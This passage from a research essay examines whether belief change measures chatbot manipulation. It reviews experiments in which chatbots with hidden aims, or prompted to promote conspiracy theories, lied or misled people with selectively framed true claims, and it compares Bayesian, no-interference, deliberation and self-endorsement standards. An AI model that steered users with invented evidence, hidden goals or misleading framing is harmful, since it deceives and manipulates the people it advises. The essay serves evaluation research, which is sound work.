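The spread of 25 is an assumption, and a spread of 30 would give −0.37. Either way, a forecast that ignored the conversation could do about as well as the language models. The best model's typical error was 20 points, compared with 22 for a forecast that everyone changes by the average amount. The researchers could find out what the transcript adds by comparing the models with a forecast based only on the first rating.

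### The same chatbot with and without a warning

A follow-up experiment, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, shows how much the outcome can change when the chatbot's instructions stay the same. In it, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. After the third reply, about half of them began seeing labels on manipulative messages and could click to read the chatbot's tactic and goal.

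People without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, and people with them moved 3.3 points. The first figure probably includes some regression to the mean, since participants chose from topics on which their first ratings were low. The 12-point difference between the groups does not have this problem.

The chatbot tried to steer people with the same set of tactics whether or not they saw labels, so the process harm was present in both groups. Its messages were not identical, because it also had instructions to back off when someone resisted. If the size of the change measured manipulation, the chatbot would have been almost five times as manipulative towards people who saw no labels. Anyone who thinks that manipulation has to be covert might accept something like this.

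The labels also lowered people's trust in the chatbot's intentions more than their willingness to act on its advice, so noticing manipulation was not the same as resisting it. Confidence in the final rating rose by about 11 points in both groups.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The 2026 conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of honest and dishonest persuasion. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to fact-checks.

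The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The table gives the average movement towards the chatbot's side and the share of its supporting claims that were false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Moved by arguing for | Moved by arguing against | False claims, for | False claims, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to lie | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, free to lie | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
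| Standard, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the chatbot was free to lie, it moved people about equally far in both directions. The truthful chatbot moved people 11.0 points when it argued against the theories, and the standard chatbot, which was free to lie, moved them 11.9 points when it argued in favour. Average ratings moved by almost the same amount whether the chatbot was mostly correcting false beliefs or mostly creating them, though the match is only approximate because the two results come from separately recruited samples.

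The study had no control group without a persuasive conversation, because earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who discussed something unrelated. The claim that the two directions are equally strong depends on beliefs staying about the same without persuasion. If belief would have risen by 2 points anyway, the upward effect in the first row would be 11.6 points instead of 13.6, and the downward effect would be 14.1 instead of 12.1.

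Telling the chatbot to be truthful cut the effect of arguing for conspiracy theories by about 60 per cent. Part of this reduction came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the chatbot did not argue for the theory, where belief fell by 14 points on average. In the rest, it had 64 per cent of the standard version's effect, even though few of its claims were false. Costello and colleagues think it misled people with true claims, by stressing suggestive details and leaving out context. A fact-checker who looked at one claim at a time would find little wrong.

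The fourth experiment used newer models. Among those that usually followed the instruction to promote a theory, more lying did not mean more persuasion:

- Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 41 per cent of its claims were false.
- Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 points, with 82 per cent false.
- Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points, with 89 per cent false.

Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, and lowered belief in them by 14.0 points.

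### Large changes, corrections and public posts

Averages can hide differences in the size of individual changes. In the first experiment, very large changes were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory, which was usually the true side. Of the people who heard that side, 16 per cent moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for the theory.

After the chatbot had promoted a theory, participants learned that it might have lied, and a second chatbot corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Someone who saw only the first and last ratings would conclude that the session had made people slightly more sceptical, and would not know that a chatbot had deceived them for several minutes.

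In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to publish it. When the chatbot argued against a theory, the share of people who would publish a post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the share who would publish a post in favour rose by about 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. The rise for Gemini was smaller.

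Those three models changed private belief ratings about as much when arguing for conspiracy theories as when arguing against them, but arguing against them had a far larger effect on the hypothetical posts. People may be more careful about what they say in public, especially if they suspect it is false. Although the posts were hypothetical, this difference is another reason not to treat a belief rating as a measure of influence in general.

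People's impressions of a chatbot are no better as a test for manipulation. In the first experiment, participants thought the chatbot made stronger arguments when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one, and they found it about equally unbiased in both roles. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, people gave both chatbots nearly identical helpfulness ratings. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) points out that participants in Sabour and colleagues' study still called the advisers with a hidden aim helpful.

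### From a changed rating to a charge of manipulation

Someone who treats belief change as a sign of manipulation has to reason roughly as follows:

1. People who talked to the chatbot changed their ratings more than comparable people who did not.
2. Therefore the conversation changed their ratings.
3. It did so by getting round their reasoning or exploiting its limits.
4. Therefore the chatbot manipulated them.

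Random assignment justifies the step from 1 to 2. The third premise needs separate evidence, because a good argument would produce the same ratings. Google DeepMind's researchers seem to accept this, since they call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" and explain that it covers both manipulation and honest persuasion.

A weaker argument would be that a large change at least makes manipulation more likely. This depends on how often manipulation and honest persuasion each produce such a change, and the studies allow a rough calculation. Suppose an observer knows only that someone in the first conspiracy experiment moved at least 40 points, and thinks beforehand that the chatbot was equally likely to have argued for or against the theory. The probability that it argued for the theory is then

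$$\frac{7}{7+16} \approx 30\%.$$

The large change makes it less likely that the chatbot promoted a conspiracy theory. In the policy experiments, the same calculation gives a 52 per cent chance that a flipped belief came from the explicitly steered chatbot rather than the other one. Even for the largest of the 12 differences, flipped preferences for a supplement, the chance is only 57 per cent.

Neither comparison is ideal, because the non-explicitly steered chatbot also hid its aim, and the chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories was free to lie in the first experiment. A fully open and honest chatbot might differ more from a manipulative one in how much it changes beliefs. But the truthful version of GPT-4o changed beliefs by 11.0 points, which suggests that the difference would still be small.

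A lack of belief change doesn't rule out manipulation, either. An attempt to manipulate someone may fail, or it may keep her holding a belief that she would otherwise have given up. A model may also refuse to try. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine automated tests of persuasion, most of them with a simulated listener, on 15 models. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation, partly because it refused.

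A low score can reflect a model's refusal to deceive rather than an inability to do so. In a test that required it to promote false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol scored low overall because it corrected the claim in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the simulated listener 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model.

### The case for measuring outcomes anyway

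The best reply is that people care about manipulation largely because of its effects. A chatbot that tries to guilt-trip users but is ignored is a smaller problem than a polite one that convinces a million people with invented statistics. The European Union's AI Act reflects a similar view, prohibiting certain manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to.

Outcome measures can also catch influence that cue detectors miss. A check for guilt, fear and urgency would miss the invented Norwegian trial, but its effect would show up in the ratings of people who read about it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* calls for audits of "belief impact" for this reason. Such audits do not require anyone to list the right tactics in advance.

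Detecting tactics from text is also hard. When two of the researchers behind the warning-label experiment coded the same 100 replies, their labels agreed only moderately, and an automated classifier's labels barely agreed with either set. The researchers instead took the labels from the chatbot's own plan for each message, which an outside auditor could not normally see.

This reply justifies measuring outcomes, but not using them to separate manipulation from honest persuasion. An auditor can use a large change in belief to decide where to look and to judge how much is at stake if something is wrong. The change doesn't show whether anything is wrong, because an honest and well-informed adviser would also produce one.

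To find out, researchers have to vary the process and keep everything else the same. They could give the chatbot a hidden aim for a random half of users, or let it use guilt with only some of them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* looks at whether a chatbot targets a weakness the user has revealed, which is another part of the process.

In the conspiracy experiments, requiring the chatbot to be truthful reduced the effect of promoting a theory from 11.9 to 4.6 points, so about 7 points seem to have depended on permission to lie. A similar experiment with heat pumps could compare a chatbot that may cite only real trials with one that may invent them. If the first moved homeowners from 20 to 43 per cent on average and the second moved them from 20 to 60, the extra 17 points would be the effect of letting it lie. The truthful chatbot's 23 points could still include some manipulation, since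 a chatbot can also mislead people by choosing which real trials to mention.

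## What a change in belief should be compared with

An experiment that compares an honest chatbot with a lying one can show how much the lies added to the change in belief, but not whether the honest chatbot's 23 points were already too many. To judge that, researchers need a reference path, the course that a person's beliefs would have taken under some stated standard. The standard might be ideal reasoning, the absence of interference, careful deliberation with other people, or the person's own judgement of how she wants her mind to change. Each standard requires different data, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same conversation.

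### Ideal Bayesian updating

An ideal reasoner starts from the person's own credence and revises it by Bayes' rule. To calculate what the homeowner's credence should be after the message, researchers need her credence before it and the strength of the message as evidence. They can ask her for her prior credence, but the strength is harder to determine because it depends on what she thinks of the source.

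Suppose a user is 20 per cent confident that heat pumps cope with frost, and a chatbot tells her about a successful cold-weather trial. If she thinks the chatbot passes on whatever it finds, the report triples her odds and she should move to 43 per cent. She might instead think it works for a manufacturer and would find a favourable trial to quote 90 per cent of the time if heat pumps cope with frost and 60 per cent of the time if they don't. The report is then only 1.5 times as likely if they cope, so she should move to 27 per cent. If she thinks the chatbot would invent a trial whenever it lacked a real one, she should stay at 20 per cent.

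The homeowner may even have reason to become more doubtful. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) considers listeners who expect a speaker to present the strongest available argument. If a heat pump seller can offer only one small trial from a mild winter, she can infer that the seller has nothing better.

*Belief change: a Bayesian perspective* calculates this kind of reference for real people, deriving an expected belief for each respondent and comparing it with the belief the respondent reached. People tended to treat contrary evidence as neutral or even favourable to their view, and they adjusted too little. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), however, found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets.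 A chatbot that sends many minor points might therefore move the homeowner further than the points warrant, even if every one of them is true.

Working out the strength of every message by hand would be impractical for long conversations, but *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* suggests a way to automate it. In the paper's simulated listener, a language model splits each message into separate claims, and the program treats each claim as evidence for or against particular beliefs in a network. The listener is designed to imitate people, including their susceptibility to certain styles of rhetoric. Without that susceptibility, it could serve as a rough reference, although the result would depend on how well a language model judges the strength of evidence.

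The main objection to the Bayesian standard is that a competent lie passes it if the homeowner trusts the chatbot. If the ideal reasoner has an accurate view of the source instead, the reference stays at 20, but this judges the homeowner by information she didn't have. Her own view of the source suits tests of her reasoning, but judging what the chatbot did to her requires an accurate one.

### What a persuader cannot do to a rational audience

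Researchers can sometimes test for ideal updating without knowing how strong each message was. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, build their theory on a simple constraint. Before a rational person hears the evidence, the average of the beliefs she might end up with must equal the belief she has now. If she expected to be more convinced tomorrow, she should already be more convinced today. The proof takes one line, adding up over every message $m$ that she might receive:

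$$\sum_m P(m)\,P(\text{true}\mid m)=\sum_m P(\text{true and } m)=P(\text{true}).$$

Suppose the homeowner is waiting for the result of a trial. She thinks it will succeed with a probability of 90 per cent if heat pumps cope with frost and 30 per cent if they don't. With a credence of 20 per cent, she expects success with a probability of $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.3=42$ per cent. Success would take her to 42.9 per cent and failure to 3.4 per cent, and the average is still 20:

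$$0.42\times 42.9\%+0.58\times 3.4\%\approx 20\%.$$

The constraint limits average beliefs but not actions. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a judge thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a defendant is guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven if the defendant is innocent. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works. When the result points to guilt, which happens 60 per cent of the time, her credence rises to 50 per cent and she convicts. Her average credence is still 30 per cent, but without the investigation she would always acquit. So a persuader can benefit even when the audience is perfectly rational, and a standard based only on average belief would not detect this.

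Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, explains that under this constraint persuaders can't systematically raise a rational audience's belief. Little applies this to partisan media. Studies consistently find that watching Fox News makes viewers more conservative, which shouldn't happen on average if viewers allow for the channel's slant. One simple explanation is that they don't fully allow for it.

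### Chatbots that argue for a random side

The same reasoning can be applied to chatbot experiments, although neither Kamenica and Gentzkow nor Little applies the theorem in the way that follows.

Suppose researchers toss a coin to decide which side a chatbot will argue, and tell participants they did so. The choice of side then carries no information about the truth, and only the quality of the arguments matters. Some arguments will be better than participants expected and others worse. Over many claims, if participants' starting credences are right on average, the average movement towards the chatbot's side should be zero. If the average is reliably positive, participants either misjudged the arguments they would hear or reasoned imperfectly.

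Someone who reasons correctly can still change her beliefs a lot if she misjudges how good chatbots are at arguing. Say the homeowner believes that a chatbot can make a convincing case for heat pumps 90 per cent of the time if the pumps cope with frost and 30 per cent of the time if they don't. In fact it makes a convincing case 95 per cent of the time either way. She follows Bayes' rule, and her credence after the conversation averages 41 per cent instead of 20. She might correct her mistake after a few such conversations. A flaw in her reasoning would probably last longer, so repeating the experiment with the same people could help to tell the two apart.

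The phrase "over many claims" matters because an average shift towards one side of a single claim can be rational. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) proves that a Bayesian's credence in the truth never falls on average, and rises if the evidence is informative. (The paper traces the idea through I. J. Good to Alan Turing.) In the trial example, the homeowner's credence will rise from 20 to 39 per cent on average if heat pumps cope, and fall to 15 per cent on average if they don't. The average stays at 20 only from her own point of view, because she doesn't know whether they cope.

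A better test for a single claim is to have the chatbot argue for it with some people and against it with others. A rational audience that knows what to expect moves towards the truth on average, whichever side it hears, because arguments against a true claim tend to be weaker than expected. If people believe the claim more after the chatbot argues for it and less after it argues against it, at least one group is moving away from the truth.

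The quiz study by Liu, Salvi and colleagues comes fairly close to this design, because a random draw decided which answer Claude argued for. The study measured accuracy, which isn't the same as credence. Still, accuracy fell sharply when Claude argued for wrong answers, and that would be hard to explain if people had known about the draw and what arguments to expect. But they didn't know about the draw, so some may have taken Claude for an honest adviser.

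This explanation is possible whenever the chatbot's side is hidden, as in the conspiracy experiments, where people learned only afterwards that the chatbot might have lied. Someone who mistakes an advocate for a neutral expert will move towards the advocate's side even if she reasons without error. Researchers could check this by asking participants, before the second rating, how likely it is that the chatbot had a fixed position.

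Telling people the chatbot's purpose should remove most of this false belief, but in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure study, ratings still rose by 6.3 points among people who had read the chatbot's instructions. This rise suggests a violation of the constraint but doesn't establish one, because the study had no group without a conversation and the arguments may have been better than a reasonable person would expect.

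The ratings also mixed expected consequences with support. Dorst explains in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that the constraint covers a person's estimate of any quantity. It therefore covers how much money the homeowner expects a heat pump to save her, but not how much she cares about saving money, which can change without any error about facts.

*Martingale Score* (2025) turns the constraint into a test of language models' reasoning. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value.) The score is the slope obtained when a model's starting belief is used to predict the change in that belief. For a Bayesian, the slope is zero, while a positive slope would mean that the model tends to become surer of its starting belief. The same calculation on people's ratings would need a correction for noise. With a reliability of .90, rating error alone gives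 a slope of −0.1, which could hide a real positive slope.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive another test from the same constraint. It needs a series of credences from each person but no record of what she heard in between. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence, and uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a credence of 50 per cent and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. If she keeps changing her mind, she should be learning something and, on average, end up more certain.

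For one step from $p$ to $p'$, the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction simplifies to

$$(p'-p)^2-\big[p(1-p)-p'(1-p')\big]=(2p-1)(p-p').$$

A Bayesian's $p'$ equals $p$ on average, so the right-hand side averages zero.

If someone's credence goes from 50 to 70 per cent and back to 50, her movement is $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$. But her uncertainty is 0.25 at both the start and the end, so the reduction is zero, and she seems to have learned nothing from the two changes.

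Yet this can happen to a perfectly rational person. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, someone at 50 per cent receives two signals, each of which points to the truth three times in four. If the signals agree, she ends at 90 or 10 per cent, with a movement of 0.085 and a reduction of 0.16. If they conflict, she goes to 75 or 25 per cent and returns to 50, with a movement of 0.125 and no reduction. Conflict happens three times in eight, and both averages come to 0.1:

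$$\tfrac58(0.085)+\tfrac38(0.125)=0.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac58(0.16)+\tfrac38(0)=0.1.$$

The equality therefore holds for averages, and a researcher can learn very little from a single path. If a person starts at 50 per cent, her total movement must exceed about 2.07 before a researcher can reject rational updating at the usual 5 per cent level. A swing of 20 points adds only 0.04, so the person would have to make more than 50 such swings. Augenblick and Rabin suspect the true threshold is nearer 1.31, but reaching that would still take 33 swings. For groups, they suggest using the test once the total movement of all the paths reaches 3. If each person's movement is 0.08, this takes 38 people.

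They applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20 per cent more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. Some people moved too much on event after event, so the excess seems to be partly a personal trait. In a large sports betting market, the movement in prices was close to the reduction in uncertainty once the researchers removed very rapid fluctuations.

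The test is good at detecting base-rate neglect, because people who underweight what they already knew keep drifting back towards 50 per cent. It is much worse at detecting one-sided persuasion. When $p$ is 50 per cent, the factor $2p-1$ is zero, so a chatbot could move everyone from 50 to 75 and the excess movement would still be zero. The average excess movement is also zero if half the participants start at 20 per cent, half start at 80, and a chatbot raises everyone by 12 points, because it is $+0.072$ in the first half and $-0.072$ in the second. For persuasion in a known direction, the average change in belief is the better test. Augenblick and Rabin also expect other tests to do better when beliefs drift towards one side.

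Rating error also inflates movement. If each rating has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, every step adds $2\sigma^2$ to the expected excess. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that is 0.02 per step, or 0.08 over four chatbot messages, which equals the total movement of the path from 50 to 70 and back. A person whose first credence was wrong will also drift towards the right one as she learns, which can create an excess or a shortfall even if she follows Bayes' rule at every step.

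### No interference

Another standard is how a person's beliefs would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues developed a version of this for recommender systems. Ideally, they would measure how a user's preferences would change if she knew about all the available content and could choose freely from it. Nobody can collect such data, so they substitute a recommender that picks items at random and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

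Natural shifts are one example of what they call "safe shifts", changes that a designer trusts not to be especially harmful. The list of safe shifts doesn't have to be complete. If a recommender changes people in ways that are far from every shift on the list, someone should investigate.

To measure the distance, they compare how much a user values the items she picks with how much she would have valued the same items on the safe path:

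$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t\cdot u_t-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

Here $x_t$ describes the item a user picks at time $t$, $u_t$ her preferences at that time, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences she would otherwise have had. Suppose months of recommendations have given her a taste for celebrity gossip. She now enjoys every item, but with the preferences she would otherwise have had, she would find them worthless, so $D$ is large.

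Carroll and colleagues tested the measure on simulated users, who drifted towards preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy. They also made users with certain preferences more predictable, which created an incentive for a recommender to push users towards those preferences. They compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with one that planned ahead. They then trained a third to plan ahead while also scoring well by the users' initial and natural preferences. The table shows the total value of the items users picked, judged in three ways.

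| Recommender | By users' current preferences | By their initial preferences | By their natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with safe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead scored best on engagement but worst on both of the other measures. It made people happy with content that their earlier selves would have disliked. The researchers trained the third recommender on the safe-shift measures, so it is no surprise that it did well on them. It is more informative that its engagement was about 30 per cent lower than that of the recommender that planned ahead freely.

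When Carroll and colleagues had to estimate users' preferences from their choices, they still ranked the recommenders correctly, but they overestimated the worst one's combined score as 8.91, when its true score was 6.33. They acknowledge that real users may also change in more complicated ways, for instance by learning about the world.

A chatbot that replied with random sentences would be useless as a reference for conversations. The natural reference is a control group that has no persuasive conversation, so the usual persuasion effect already measures how far beliefs moved from where they would have been without interference, at least for group averages. A neutral chatbot is another option. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* uses one-sided information cards as the reference. Its published percentages imply that explicit steering roughly doubled the odds of a flipped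 belief about public policy compared with the cards. This comparison shows only how much influence the chatbot adds beyond one-sided reading, and its total influence could be larger.

No interference is a flawed standard because it counts help as interference. If the homeowner would have stayed at 20 per cent without the chatbot, then giving her an accurate account of a real trial counts as 23 points of interference. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems, because they prefer to err on the side of caution. That may be reasonable for a video feed, where a user loses little if her tastes stay the same, but it is less reasonable for a chatbot that people consult to learn something.

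### Deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the changes in opinion that chatbots produce with those produced by deliberative polls, which most people would consider a fair way to change minds. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree. They then answer the same questions again, and the change in their average answers is the reference. People with opposed politics could accept this standard because they have to agree only on the process, not on which way opinion should move.

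The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. They randomly assigned each of 4,088 Americans one of 12 groups of proposals and one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with the model for about ten minutes, and the rest talked with it about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade the participants.

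Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it in the chatbot conversations. The association was statistically significant for the questions on American politics ($p=0.02$) and for those on chatbots ($p=0.01$). The people who talked about travel showed no such pattern, so the pattern seems to have come from discussing the proposals. The six models had similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5's replies as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others'.

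Deliberation and the chatbots differed in their effects on polarisation. Deliberation reduced the standard deviation of people's views by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas the chatbot conversations were followed by an increase of about 0.1 points. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed with the chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which members of a mixed discussion group are less likely to do, but they didn't test this. The increase in spread was also not significantly larger than in the group that talked about travel ($p=0.07$), so it is safer to conclude only that the chatbots failed to reduce polarisation.

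A positive association is also a fairly lenient standard. Suppose deliberation raises support for three proposals by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 points, and a chatbot raises it by 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8. The correlation is perfect, even though the chatbot raised support for each proposal by a full point more than deliberation did. Researchers should therefore compare the size of the changes as well as their pattern. It would also help to include a chatbot with a hidden aim, to find out whether a manipulative system would score worse than the six that Hewitt and colleagues tested.

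The researchers list several limits of their approach. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing material, so no poll is free of bias. Polls also go out of date, which is why they left out immigration. The standard reflects Western democratic ideals, and all the data come from the United States. Most awkwardly, a chatbot might have information that the deliberators lacked and move people in the opposite direction for good reasons. The researchers advise examining large differences one by one, and warn developers against training models to match the polls.

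For the homeowner, the cost of deliberative polls is the more immediate problem. Nobody has held one on whether heat pumps work well in frost, and the result of one would describe citizens on average, not someone with her house and budget.

### The person's own judgement

The remaining standard is what the person herself would accept. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that comparing paths cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones without knowledge of the person's preferences about her own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish that she didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them. A recommender that gave this author a taste for mushrooms would shift the author's preferences far from their natural path, but the author would welcome the change.

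People also care how their minds are changed. The homeowner may be happy to let a real trial change her mind but object to a chatbot that uses an invented deadline, even if both lead her to the same heat pump. Ashton and Franklin call preferences of this kind preference-change preferences. A system could respect them by asking for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content.

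To use this standard, researchers would ask people before the conversation which kinds of influence they accept, and perhaps which of their views they would like to reconsider. The answers should be fairly dependable, since Ashton and Franklin expect such preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. For example, a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could change the deeper preference first and then obtain consent honestly. A chatbot could slowly persuade someone to admire quick decisions, for instance, and she would then willingly agree to be hurried.

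Researchers could also show the person the chatbot's instructions afterwards, tell her which trials were real, and ask whether she stands by her new view. This test is close to Tarsney's standard of informed approval. It also works well for lies, because few people will endorse a belief after learning that somebody made up the evidence.

However, the conversation has already changed the person who gives the answer. If a chatbot has made the homeowner value thrift above comfort, she will judge the change by her new values and probably approve. The more complete the change, the more likely she is to endorse it. People may also say they stand by a view to avoid looking gullible. The disclosure can also persuade, pushing someone past the view she would have reached with honest advice, much as the correction in the conspiracy experiments left belief below its starting level.

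Asking people about a change in belief both before and after it happens would catch more cases than asking only once. It is hard to call a change manipulation if the person said in advance that she would welcome it and still endorses it when she knows how it came about. If her two answers conflict, researchers can't assume the later one is wiser.

### Which standards fit the data that exist

Most chatbot studies have a control group, so researchers can already use them to apply the no-interference standard. *The Hidden Puppet Master* instead measures impact as the change from each person's initial belief, so an audit based on it would need a better point of comparison.

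Few existing data sets allow a Bayesian comparison. Wu and colleagues recorded the probabilities that participants gave to factual claims before and after an AI response, but a researcher would also need to know how reliable each participant thought the AI was. The movement test needs a series of probabilities. PersuasionTrace has a rating after every message, but people rated their agreement with a statement rather than its probability, and $p(1-p)$ measures uncertainty only if $p$ is a probability. One experiment could allow both tests if participants gave probabilities for checkable claims after each message and knew that the AI's side was chosen at random.

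The deliberation standard is available for the 65 proposals and little else. As for people's own judgement, Hewitt and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot had changed their views, and about 44 per cent said yes. The researchers didn't add a question asking whether those people were glad of the change.

The choice of standard affects the verdict. The table applies each standard to four things a chatbot might do, assuming the homeowner's views would have stayed the same without the chatbot. In the Bayesian column, the ideal reasoner has an accurate view of the source.

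| What the chatbot does | Ideal Bayesian updating | No interference | Deliberation | Her own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a real trial, and she moves from 20 to 43% | No excess | 23 points of influence | Probably acceptable | Probably acceptable |
| Invents the trial, and she moves from 20 to 43% | 23 points too far | 23 points of influence | Suspect, if deliberators would have checked | Unacceptable once she knows |
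| Makes her care more about her grandchildren's future, so that she supports subsidies | Does not apply, as no probability changed | Counts as influence | Depends on whether deliberation has the same effect | Depends on whether she welcomes it |
| Flatters every user, so that supporters and opponents both grow surer | Too far, as they learned nothing | Average change near zero | Suspect, as views spread apart | Many users would approve |

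Only the no-interference standard gives the same answer for the real trial and the invented one. The standards disagree most about the flattering chatbot. Researchers who compare only averages will learn nothing from a control group, and the users themselves may be delighted. Deliberation can also miss an error. If people in general overreact to a stream of weak arguments, citizens in a discussion group will probably do the same, and a chatbot that exploits this error could lead users to nearly the same conclusions.
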